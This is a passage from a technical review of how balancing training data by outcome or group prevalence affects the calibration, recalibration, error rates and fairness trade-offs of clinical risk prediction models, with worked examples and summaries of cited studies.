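The formula requires two conditions. Each person's group must be an input to the model or be fully determined by the other inputs, and balancing must leave the distribution of features unchanged within each combination of group and outcome. Loss weights meet the second condition exactly, and random copying and deletion meet it on average. Preferential sampling does not, because it selects borderline records to copy or delete. Artificial records meet it only if the generator reproduces the real distribution of features.

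The model also has to respond to the weights, which large networks sometimes don't.

### When the model can only partly infer the group

If group is not an input, the model estimates risk from the features x alone, averaging over the groups that a person with those features might belong to. Reweighing then multiplies the odds by the average weight of cases with features x, divided by the average weight of non-cases with features x. Each average depends on what proportion of those cases or non-cases come from each group.

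Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, derive a neat version of this for a developer who adds cases to the lower-prevalence group until it matches the other. The shift is

ln(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x)),

where OR is the odds ratio between the groups' prevalences and ω(x) is the lower-prevalence group's share of all cases with features x. In the example, the developer would add 1,000 cases to group B to raise its prevalence to 20%. Where every case with features x comes from group B, the shift is the full 0.81. Where none does, it is zero. If the features reveal nothing about the group, ω(x) is B's overall share of cases, two thirds, and everyone's log-odds rise by 0.61, including those of people in group A.

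The same reasoning applies to reweighing to the pooled 12%. Suppose signs of disease look the same in both groups, and the only clue in an image to the patient's group is a bone shape found in 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

| What the image reveals about the group | Shift in group A | Shift in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.61 | +0.20 |
| Only the bone shape | −0.26 with the shape, +0.14 without it | −0.26 with the shape, +0.14 without it |
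| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The developer may then be unable to correct the scores exactly. Balancing has raised the log-odds of a person in group A without the bone shape by 0.14, so adding the textbook 0.61 would move their score further from the true value. To reverse the shift exactly, the developer would need to know, for every image, how likely a case and a non-case with that appearance are to belong to each group. Those probabilities would have to come from another model, which would have its own errors. Applying a single curve to the scores would not reverse the shift exactly either, because two people with the same score can need different corrections.

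Even perfectly reversing the effect of balancing on the predicted probabilities would recover only the risk given the image, averaged over the groups. A model trained on the unweighted records estimates that risk directly, and its predictions may still be miscalibrated within each group.

This problem can be severe when a model can't use the group at all. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examines methods that remove information about the group from a model's features, and reports two standard measures of calibration. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, so a negative value means that scores are too high. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means that scores are too extreme.

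When the researchers aligned the features across groups, the intercept became negative in the lower-prevalence group and positive in the higher-prevalence group. The slopes also changed. In the lower-prevalence group, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06 on US census data and from 0.98 to 0.51 on Dutch census data. Adding a constant to each group's log-odds would not have corrected the slopes.

### Class balancing moves everyone the same way

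Class balancing also distorts probabilities, but it is much easier to undo. Making cases and non-cases equally common among the 10,000 people multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 7.3, which adds 1.99 to their log-odds. Someone with a true risk of 30% gets a predicted risk of 76% in either group. The weights depend only on the outcome, so it makes no difference whether the model can infer the group. The ranking of people by risk stays the same, and subtracting 1.99 from everyone's log-odds restores the original risks.

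Prevalence balancing preserves the ranking of people by predicted risk within each group but changes it between groups. Someone in A with a true risk of 40% gets a score of 27%, while someone in B with a true risk of 30% gets 34%. In the example with four test results, AUROC stays at 0.78 within each group but falls from 0.80 to 0.78 for everyone together. Applying the same correction to all the scores cannot restore the original ranking.

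Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they over-sample rare kinds of people. Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs (2017), in *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies*, note that over-sampling cases alone leaves the slopes of a correctly specified logistic regression intact in large samples, so only its intercept needs adjusting. They also simulated studies that took equal numbers from all four combinations of a disease and a binary exposure. The exposure halved the odds of disease in the population, but this was not visible in the samples.

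Logistic regression models that ignored the sampling ranked people in the full population less well than models that corrected for it, although two of the corrections did not help significantly when the other features were normally distributed. On hepatitis records over-sampled by sex and by survival, every correction improved the ranking significantly, to about the level of a model trained on a far larger unaltered sample.

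With random forests, which average many decision trees, most corrections instead failed to help or made the ranking worse. The exception was a correction that drew artificial records from a distribution fitted to each combination. A developer therefore can't assume that reversing the weights during training will work equally well for every kind of model.

### Evidence from class balancing

Most measurements of the damage to calibration come from class balancing, which moves the prevalence in the training data to 50%. This makes them a good test of the formula, but they don't measure how much calibration diverges between groups.

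Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this pattern in logistic regression models that predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing the classes. The calibration intercept was about 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula predicts an intercept of −1.44 after balancing, because about 19% of the training tumours were malignant. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, decisions based on the balanced models did more harm than treating nobody.

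Their simulations also fit the formula. At a prevalence of 10%, typical intercepts were −2.1 or lower, and the formula gives −2.2. At 1%, they were −4.5 or lower, and the formula gives −4.6.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They tested random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial cases. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which means the predictions became worse.

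Four of their models show where the formula works and fails. XGBoost is a popular version of gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from a long sequence of decision trees.

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Intercept the formula predicts | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
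| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |

For undersampling, all four intercepts are close to the values the formula predicts. The sepsis model has a positive intercept because most patients survived, so balancing made it underestimate their chances of survival. For oversampling and SMOTE, the formula is accurate for some models and badly overstates the shift for others. It can also overstate the shift for undersampling. For weekly episodes of low blood sugar, the XGBoost intercept was −1.02, but the predicted value was −2.24.

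A likely reason for the failures is that flexible tree models, like large networks, can fit individual records closely, so copying a case ten times changes the predictions around that case but has little effect elsewhere. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024), which simulated 18 settings with six algorithms. Balancing nearly always led to overestimated risks, but random forests trained on oversampled data often stayed well calibrated. On real intensive care records, however, those forests also overestimated risk.

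Carriero and colleagues also adjusted each model's intercept after training. This was guaranteed to bring the calibration intercept to zero because they fitted the adjustment on the test data. The adjustment did not change the calibration slopes, which oversampling had made worse for most algorithms at 2% prevalence. Even after the adjustment, models trained on balanced data were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data.

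These studies are easy to count more than once. The preprint by Carriero and colleagues and their 2025 article in *Statistics in Medicine*, which has almost the same title, are one study. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that resampling damages calibration, but it draws on Carriero and van den Goorbergh, so it adds little independent support.

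### Undersampling, SMOTE and tree models

The most extreme figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), which balanced classes in five public datasets and trained two kinds of tree model on each. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of people with similar predicted risk. In a dataset with 70 non-cases for every case, undersampling raised this error from 0.008 to 0.395.

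Liu attributes most of the increase to the size of the training set, which undersampling had cut to about 50 records. The evidence is that a second model, trained on a random sample of the same size, had an error of 0.397. But cases also made up half of that sample, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. A sample of 50 with the original mix would contain at most about one case.

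Balancing alone could plausibly cause most of the error. Only 1.4% of the people in this dataset had the outcome, and under the formula, balancing would raise the predicted probability for someone with that risk to 50%. Undersampling also raised the error on US census records, from 0.022 to 0.123, even though it left far more data there.

Averaged over all five datasets, the error rose from 0.052 to 0.064 with random oversampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.058 with class weights. These modest increases again suggest that tree models respond only partly to copied or weighted cases.

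SMOTE places each artificial case at a random point on the line between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours among the cases. When Liu tried to undo SMOTE's effect with the log-odds formula, the calibration error of the gradient boosting models rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On the census records, the error more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic recalibration, which fits a rising curve to real outcomes, cut the average error to 0.026.

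Liu argues that interpolation changes what cases look like, which breaks the condition that features within each outcome class stay the same. This is true of SMOTE, but it may not fully explain the result. In the clinical comparison, SMOTE shifted the logistic regression intercept for coronary disease almost exactly as predicted, but barely shifted the gradient boosting intercept for 48-hour death. If the added cases barely change a tree model's predicted probabilities, the formula will overcorrect them. Liu did not test the formula on random oversampling, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

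Evidence supports the formula where its conditions hold. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derive a correction for random over- and undersampling and test it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUROC.

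### Reversing the shift

A developer can correct a model trained on balanced data by adding logit(d) − logit(q) to the predicted log-odds of everyone in a group, where d is the group's prevalence in the deployment population and q is the balanced prevalence. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that the corrected scores are calibrated within each group if the original scores were calibrated at the balanced prevalence and the distribution of features within each outcome class has not changed.

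If the deployment population has the same prevalences as the original records, the developer adds 0.61 to the predicted log-odds in group A and subtracts 0.20 in group B. This returns the scores of 19% in group A and 34% in group B to 30%.

The correction should use the best estimate of prevalence in the deployment population, which often differs from that in the original records. If a good survey finds a prevalence of 15% in group A instead of the recorded 20%, the developer should add only 0.26 to the predicted log-odds in that group. Like weighting, this corrects only for healthy people missing from the records at random, not for missed diagnoses.

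Before reversing the shift, the developer should check that it happened. If the weights had no effect on the network, someone in group A with a true risk of 30% already scores 30%, and adding 0.61 to the log-odds would raise that to 44%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024), which deals with classifiers for many categories of very unequal size, recommends using a model's predictions, instead of the training counts, to estimate the prevalence it has learned. For a balanced model, this means taking the weighted average of each group's scores on the training records. If the averages are not close to the target prevalence, the developer should recalibrate on real outcomes.

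### Recalibrating on real outcomes

The simplest way to recalibrate is to correct each group's scores with a single number, chosen so that the group's average corrected score equals its observed prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses one such number for a whole population, using a pilot sample with known outcomes. It then keeps that number fixed and uses separate patients to set the decision thresholds and to measure performance. If the outcome is an event within two years, the pilot sample takes at least two years to collect.

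The adjustment has to be found by solving for the value that brings the average score to the right level, not by subtracting one average from the other on the log-odds scale. In the example with four test results, the balanced scores in group A average 13.5% and should average 20%. The difference between logit(20%) and logit(13.5%) is 0.47, but the adjustment that produces an average of 20% is 0.61.

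Small samples give imprecise adjustments. With 500 people from group A, of whom about 100 are cases, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 0.25 in log-odds, so someone with a true risk of 30% could get a score from 25% to 36%. That range is still closer to the true risk than the unadjusted score of 19%. In group B, the same sample size gives a margin of about 0.32, which is larger than the needed correction of 0.20. The formula is the better choice for group B if its conditions hold and the group's prevalence is well known.

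One number per group is enough to restore calibration if the calibration slope is close to 1. Otherwise, the developer also needs to fit a slope (Platt scaling) or use a flexible rising curve (isotonic regression), both of which need more data. Liu found that either method reduced the calibration error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.025 or less, below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so this result does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

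Kina and Petersen point out that correcting each group separately requires knowing every person's group at the time of prediction. Without that information, a developer can only fit one correction for everyone, which leaves the 0.81 difference between A and B in place.

The recalibration data must also represent the people who will use the service, and their outcomes must be recorded accurately. If the gap between groups in the training records was an artefact, recalibrating on more records from the same source will bring the gap back into the predictions. The data must also contain no copied or artificial records. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaves no unaltered data for recalibration or testing.

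After recalibration, each group's average score still needs checking against new outcomes. If prevalence rises in one group, that group's scores will become too low, no matter how the developer trained the model.

### What balancing has achieved once the gap is back

When the gap in prevalence between groups is real, recalibration brings back the gap in predicted probabilities that balancing removed. In the example, the score for a strong test result goes from 52% in both groups back to 67% in A and 47% in B. Standard training would have produced the same scores, so balancing and then recalibrating achieves nothing if data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough to learn the true risks.

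Balancing could still help when data are limited. If recognising the group doesn't improve a model's predictions during training, the model may learn more about the disease. The correction can then add the difference in prevalence as one number per group, which a developer can change when the model moves to a clinic with different patients. But unequal weights make the training data less informative, and each correction adds some error.

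Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that class balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks patients by risk. Prevalence balancing should be judged the same way, by comparing the balanced model's AUROC within each group to that of a model trained without balancing and recalibrated on the same data. If the balanced model doesn't rank patients better in at least one group, there is little reason to prefer it.

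Some developers will want to keep the gap closed, either because it was an artefact or because they have decided to override a real difference. If the gap was an artefact, they should recalibrate each group to its true prevalence. If they are overriding a real difference, they should not present the scores as probabilities of disease. They could instead apply thresholds of 31% in group A and 17% in group B to calibrated scores, which would produce the same decisions and make the policy visible to the people who have to defend it.

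They may not need to balance the training data, because the same formula can adjust a standard model's scores to a common prevalence after training. Kina and Petersen recalibrated a chest X-ray model this way, separately for patients with and without a chest drain, which greatly reduced the model's reliance on the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

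## What balancing does to accuracy and to each group's errors

Lowering one group's scores and raising another's also changes the share of sick people a model misses in each group. In the example with four test results and a 20% treatment threshold, a model trained on the original records misses 25% of the cases in group A, where the disease is more common, and 60% of those in group B. Trained on the reweighed records, it misses 40% in each group. The original model also flags 25% of healthy people in A and 5% in B, while the reweighed model flags 15% in both.

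The reweighed model satisfies equalised odds, but it gets there partly by missing 60 more ill people in group A.

### Which group pays

Ionescu and colleagues ran simulations to test how this loss depends on a group's size and prevalence. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, with a prevalence of 10% in group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the people, giving six conditions. The labels were always correct, so every prevalence gap was real. In each of 3,000 repetitions, the researchers trained six kinds of model on 7,000 people, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the other 3,000 people at a 50% threshold.

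The worst result occurred when the minority group had the higher prevalence. With logistic regression, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups' false negative rates narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and 74% of that narrowing came from the increase in the minority's rate.

When the minority had the lower prevalence, reweighing cut its false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by only 2.0. The difference between the groups narrowed from 15.8 points to 2.6, and only 15% of that narrowing came from the majority's increase. When prevalence was already equal, reweighing changed neither group's rate by more than 0.1 points.

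The pattern was similar for all six models, though weaker for those built from decision trees. These are the changes in the false negative rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Higher-prevalence minority | Higher-prevalence half (13.5% against 10%) | Higher-prevalence majority | Lower-prevalence minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with L2 penalty | +6.2 | +3.7 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
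| Neural network | +5.8 | +3.5 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +3.2 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +4.4 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +2.7 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

Oddly, reweighing widened the gap between the groups' false negative rates for the single decision tree when group A was a minority with the higher prevalence. The rates differed by only 0.3 points before reweighing and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards, because group A's rate rose by 4.5 points while group B's hardly changed.

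Something similar can happen with real patients. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reports that reweighing by language created a bias where there had been none. The ratio between the language groups' true positive rates went from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equality, and the ratio between their false positive rates went from 0.84 to 0.29. Reweighing by neighbourhood deprivation also widened the differences between racial groups. The study's weights may have depended only on group, not outcome, in which case they did not balance prevalence. Either way, a developer should measure the gap in error rates before trying to correct it.

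### Why a small group moves furthest

The pooled prevalence is an average weighted by group size. Balancing to it moves a group with a share w of the records a fraction 1 − w of the way from its own prevalence to that of the remaining records. For example, a group with 20% of the records moves 80% of the way, and a group with 80% moves 20% of the way.

In the simulation, balancing lowered the prevalence in a higher-prevalence minority from 13.5% to 10.7% and raised it in the majority from 10% to 10.7%. The higher-prevalence group's scores fell by 0.26 on the log-odds scale when it was the minority, by 0.16 to 0.18 when it was half of the data, and by 0.07 when it was the majority.

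The number of extra missed cases also depends on how many of a group's cases have scores just above the threshold. With groups of equal size, the higher-prevalence group's false negative rate rose by 3.6 points when the prevalences were 13.5% and 10%, but by 5.3 points when they were 10% and 7%, although the shifts were almost the same.

In the Los Angeles study of postpartum depression, reweighing moved the difference in false negative rates by about 20 points, compared with 8 for the higher-prevalence minority in the simulation. The models' weaker discrimination may help explain the larger effect. Wong and colleagues report average AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.64, whereas the simulated models scored 0.93 to 0.96. A model that barely separates patients with the outcome from those without it gives them similar scores, so a small shift can move a large part of a group across a threshold.

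### Why overall accuracy hides the change

Reweighing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for every model and condition that Ionescu and colleagues tested. Their average results for logistic regression, when the minority group had the higher prevalence, imply roughly these counts among 10,000 people.

| | A (2,000 people), before | A, after | B (8,000 people), before | B, after |
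|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 83 | 99 | 328 | 311 |
| False alarms | 66 | 51 | 210 | 227 |
| All errors | 149 | 150 | 538 | 538 |

After balancing, the model misses 16 more cases in group A and 17 fewer in group B, while false alarms fall in A and rise in B. Total errors go from 687 to 688. But group A has 270 cases and group B has 800, so missing the same number of cases affects a much larger share of A's.

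Accuracy hardly changes because, at a 50% threshold, the only predictions that flip are for people whose predicted risk was close to 50%. Lowering group A's log-odds by 0.26 changes the prediction from positive to negative for people whose true risk is between 50% and about 57%. Slightly more than half of them are ill, so the extra missed cases and the avoided false alarms nearly cancel out.

At lower thresholds, accuracy can rise even when decisions get worse. In the example with four test results, where the hospital treats anyone above 20%, reweighing raises accuracy in group A from 75% to 80% because it avoids more false alarms than it adds missed cases. But the hospital considers a missed case as bad as four false alarms, and by that standard group A is worse off.

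Ionescu and colleagues tested only the 50% threshold, which is high for a disease that affects about 10% of people. Their models also received group membership as an input, and none of the other features was related to it. When a model has to infer the group from other features, the effects may be harder to predict. Ionescu and colleagues cite *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) for theoretical work that suggests this.

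### What full demographic parity would cost

Reweighing is supposed to make predictions independent of the group, but in the simulation it only roughly halved the difference between the groups' rates of positive calls. The difference fell from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1 when group A was a minority with the higher prevalence, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when it was a minority with the lower prevalence.

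The remainder follows from simple arithmetic. After reweighing, the model had a true positive rate of about 62% and a false positive rate of about 3% in both groups. If two groups share the same rates, their positive calls differ by

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × prevalence gap.

With a prevalence gap of 3.5 points, this comes to about 2.1 points. More people in group A are ill and show signs of it, so a model that detects those signs equally well in both groups will still flag more people in A.

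Closing the difference completely would cause more errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a model satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them.

Let p_A and p_B be the groups' prevalences, e_A and e_B their error rates, and s the share of people who receive a positive call, which demographic parity makes the same in both groups. A group's share of positive calls can differ from its prevalence only through errors, since each false alarm adds one person and each missed case removes one. Therefore

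|p_A − s| ≤ e_A and |p_B − s| ≤ e_B.

The distance from p_A to p_B cannot exceed the distance from p_A to s plus the distance from s to p_B, so

|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − s| + |s − p_B| ≤ e_A + e_B.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap. The bound doesn't determine each group's share of the errors, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* points out that one group may bear all of them.

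Suppose a test is perfect, and 20% of group A's 2,000 members and 10% of group B's 8,000 are ill. A hospital could reach parity by flagging 10% of each group. It would make no mistakes in B but miss 200 people in A, half of those who are ill, for an overall error rate of 2%. It could instead flag 20% of each group, which would produce no mistakes in A but 800 false alarms in B, for an overall error rate of 8%. A developer who wants parity with the fewest total errors would choose the first option, and all the errors would then be in the smaller group.

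The reweighed models in the simulation did not reach parity, so this bound does not apply to them directly. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for partial parity, which subtracts the remaining difference in positive calls from the prevalence gap. For the higher-prevalence minority, the error rates must add up to at least 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4 points. They added up to about 14, so ordinary prediction errors contributed far more than the minimum required by the bound.

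Moving a model towards parity can reduce accuracy only slightly at first, then much more as the remaining gap narrows. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict high income from US census data while penalising it if a second network could infer a person's sex from its internal features. A moderately strong penalty reduced the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the difference by only another 0.4 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

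*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* tested a related method on five tabular datasets of personal data, after deleting half of the positive examples from the lower-prevalence group. Making the features look the same in both groups cut the gap between their positive prediction rates to 5 percentage points or less. It also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and moved the model further from equalised odds on four of the five datasets. On two chest X-ray tasks, AUROC fell by only 0.01 and the equalised-odds gap roughly halved. None of these experiments balanced prevalence, so they indicate how much enforcing parity can harm a model's performance, but not how much reweighing would.

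### A theorem in favour of balancing

Ma and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of balancing. They add cases to the lower-prevalence group, B, until its prevalence matches group A's. Their model does not receive the group as an input and flags anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

Adding cases can only raise predicted risks, so the ideal version of the model flags everyone it flagged before and some other people too. Neither group's true positive rate can fall. The gap between them narrows if group B gains more than group A, and the theorem guarantees this under four main assumptions:

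- Among cases with scores just below the threshold, group B's share is larger than its share of all cases.
- A meaningful proportion of all cases have scores in that range.
- After balancing, the model still finds at least as large a share of A's cases as of B's, so group B does not overtake group A.
- The added cases look like group B's real cases.

In the training set of 10,000 people, two thirds of the cases are in group B. Suppose that 77% of the cases just below the threshold are in group B, and that each unit of log-odds in that range contains 15% of all cases. Raising B's prevalence to 20% increases the predicted log-odds of people in this range by 0.67, which moves another 10% of all cases above the threshold. Because B's share of these cases is larger than its share of all cases, its true positive rate rises by 11.6 points and A's by 7.1, narrowing the gap by 4.5 points.

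The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, which fails if the disease looks the same in both groups. Group B's share of cases is then two thirds at every score, and the theorem guarantees nothing. There is also no gap to narrow, because a model that ignores the group finds the same share of cases in each. The theorem therefore concerns groups whose cases look different. Balancing does not make those cases look alike, and Ma and colleagues note that a gap can remain even after perfect balancing.

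They also prove a version for making all four combinations of group and outcome equal in size. It needs further assumptions, including that neither group's prevalence exceeds 50% and that the higher-prevalence group is still the larger one once the prevalences are equal. These assumptions rule out many cases in which a small group has a high prevalence, and those are the cases where Ionescu and colleagues found the most harm.

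Ma and colleagues also prove that training on equal cells gives nearly the lowest possible error rate, but only in a population where the four cells are equally common. They acknowledge that a model trained on the original data may be more accurate in the real population.

### What their experiments found

In one simulation, Ma and colleagues trained logistic regression on 9,000 artificial people and tested it on equal numbers from each cell. The last two rows use their own method, which tries adding different amounts to each cell and keeps the combination with the smallest gap among those whose accuracy stays within a set limit.

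| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy on the balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Equal cells, by weighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Equal cells, with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Chosen amounts, by weighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Chosen amounts, with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because cases made up a third of the original training data but half of the test set, so the unbalanced model was tested at a prevalence it had not trained for. Using the same number of examples for each combination of group and outcome also balances the classes overall and the group sizes, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from balancing prevalence across groups.

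Another of their simulations better isolates the effect of balancing prevalence. Each group had 3,000 people. Half of group A were cases, and the researchers reduced group B's cases from 1,500 to 30. In this setup, making the cells equal has the same effect as raising B's prevalence to A's. It produced a much smaller gap in true positive rates than standard training did over most of that range.

When group B's cases became extremely rare, the unbalanced model's gap also shrank, but only because it detected fewer cases in both groups. A small gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a model works well for either group.

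In a test on real data, the researchers used COMPAS records to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The models used age, criminal history and whether the charge was a felony, but not sex. Over 100 random splits of the data, making the cells equal narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women, whether it was done by weighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model that generated artificial defendants. Choosing the amounts for each cell narrowed the gap further.

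The results for accuracy were less favourable. When the researchers set separate thresholds for men and women to keep the gap within a fixed limit, models trained on equal cells were sometimes less accurate than models trained on the original data. Their adaptive method was more accurate than both, which suggests that exactly equal cells have no special advantage.

A higher true positive rate is also a doubtful benefit here, because a positive prediction labels someone as likely to reoffend. If a model trained on balanced data identifies more of the women who reoffend by flagging more women overall, it will probably also mislabel more women who don't.

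### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Ionescu and colleagues set both groups' prevalence to the pooled value, which lowers scores in the higher-prevalence group. Ma and colleagues raised the lower prevalence to match the higher one, which doesn't change anyone's prediction from positive to negative. The example with four test results shows the effect of each choice at a 20% threshold.

| Training data | Cases missed, A | Cases missed, B | Healthy people flagged, A | Healthy people flagged, B | Weighted harm in the real population | Error rate with equal cells |
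|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 3,080 | 28.8% |
| Both groups at the pooled 12% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 15% | 3,240 | 27.5% |
| B raised to A's 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3,400 | 25.0% |

Weighted harm counts each false alarm once and each missed case four times, in line with the hospital's threshold. Both kinds of balancing close the gap in missed cases between the groups. With the pooled target, the hospital misses more cases in group A. With the higher target, nothing changes for group A, but the hospital treats 1,440 more healthy people in group B to find 280 more who are ill. It therefore treats about five more healthy people for each additional ill person it finds, which exceeds the four it was willing to accept.

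The last two columns rank the options in opposite orders. In the real population, 90% of group B is healthy, so a higher false-alarm rate there adds many errors. An error rate that weights all cells equally gives B's 800 cases as much weight as its 7,200 healthy people, so the same false alarms raise it less. When a study reports that balancing improved accuracy, a reader needs to know which population the test set represents.

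Developers can choose the target prevalence according to whether a positive call helps or harms people. If it brings help and nobody should lose that help, raising the lower group's prevalence to match the higher group's is safer than reweighing both to the pooled figure, provided the service can handle more false alarms. If a positive call is harmful, as with a prediction of reoffending, a lower target is safer because raising scores causes the harm.

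### Making one group worse off to reach parity

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise fairness methods for "levelling down", which means narrowing gaps between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else, or by making every group worse off. In cancer screening, for example, a model could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve better, without detecting any more in the other group.

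In practice, fairness methods commonly narrow gaps between groups by making performance worse for all of them. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) found this effect when existing methods were applied to image classifiers, and the groups that had done best lost the most. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes the same effect when developers choose thresholds to equalise error rates. In one comparison, the model met its fairness constraint, but performance fell by 5.7 percentage points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off subgroup.

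Reweighing is usually not levelling down in this strict sense. In the simulation with a higher-prevalence minority, reweighing made logistic regression miss 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. The decision tree came much closer to levelling down, because it missed more of the minority's cases and found almost no more of the majority's.

A stricter standard would rule out both results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a no-harm condition to the usual fairness criteria, so a method cannot pass by reducing performance. If developers apply that condition to each group's missed cases, reweighing to the pooled prevalence will tend to fail it whenever the prevalence gap between groups is real and the labels are accurate.

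There is still a serious argument for accepting the transfer. Before reweighing, the simulated model missed 41% of ill people in group B and 31% in group A. Someone in B might reasonably object that their chance of a diagnosis should not depend on how common the disease is among other people of their sex or race.

But someone in group A could object just as reasonably. After reweighing, people in A need a true risk of about 57% to get a positive call, while people in B need only 48%. A patient in A with a 55% risk therefore goes untreated, while a patient in B with a 49% risk is treated. The first objection is based on treating equally ill people alike, and the second on treating people with the same known risk alike. The second is more persuasive when treatment helps and the risks are accurate, because a doctor deciding whom to treat knows only the risk.

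If the labels are wrong, measured accuracy may fall even when the model has become more accurate. Suppose doctors have diagnosed only 60% of the ill people in a group, and balancing leads the model to flag 40 more of its members, 30 of whom are ill. Only 18 of those 30 have a diagnosis, so judged against the records, the model has made 18 correct calls and 22 false alarms. Compared with leaving all 40 unflagged, it makes 4 fewer calls that match the records but 20 more that are actually correct.

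This reply justifies raising scores in the group whose cases doctors overlooked, but reweighing to the pooled prevalence also lowers scores in a group whose records were accurate, which the reply does not justify. The reply also needs evidence from outside the records that doctors overlooked cases, because without it the same argument could excuse any loss of accuracy.

In postpartum depression, whether balancing helps or harms can depend on whether the recorded rates are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues use it as their example of a minority with higher prevalence, the situation in which reweighing did the most harm. But Liu and colleagues found lower rates among non-White patients. If those rates reflect missed diagnoses, raising these patients' scores could correct an error.

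## When balancing stops a model using group membership as a shortcut

Developers also balance data to change which features a model relies on. Among the 1,000 invented patients, those with a shadow on the scan have a 75% risk in group A and a 27% risk in group B. After reweighing, the weighted risk is 64% in both groups, so detecting signs of a patient's group no longer helps the model fit the training data.

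Balancing is most useful when the link between group and outcome will be weaker, or reversed, where the model is used. A bone shape that reveals the group is then a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. If the difference in prevalence between groups is real and will persist, the same bone shape makes predictions more accurate.

### Which way the arrows point

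Whether balancing removes a shortcut depends on how the data were generated, which researchers describe with causal diagrams. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In a diagram for a chest scan, one arrow runs from the disease to the shadow on the scan, and another runs from the group to the bone shape. A hidden factor, such as a hospital's referral policy, may link group and disease in the records even though neither causes the other.

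Schrouff and colleagues call tasks like this anti-causal, because the model infers a cause (the disease) from its effects (the pixels). In a causal task, the inputs help cause the outcome. For example, the text of a review affects whether readers find it helpful, and smoking affects whether someone gets lung disease. Many medical models have both kinds of input, such as an X-ray and a smoking history. Whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs is a separate question from why the groups differ in prevalence, presentation or labelling.

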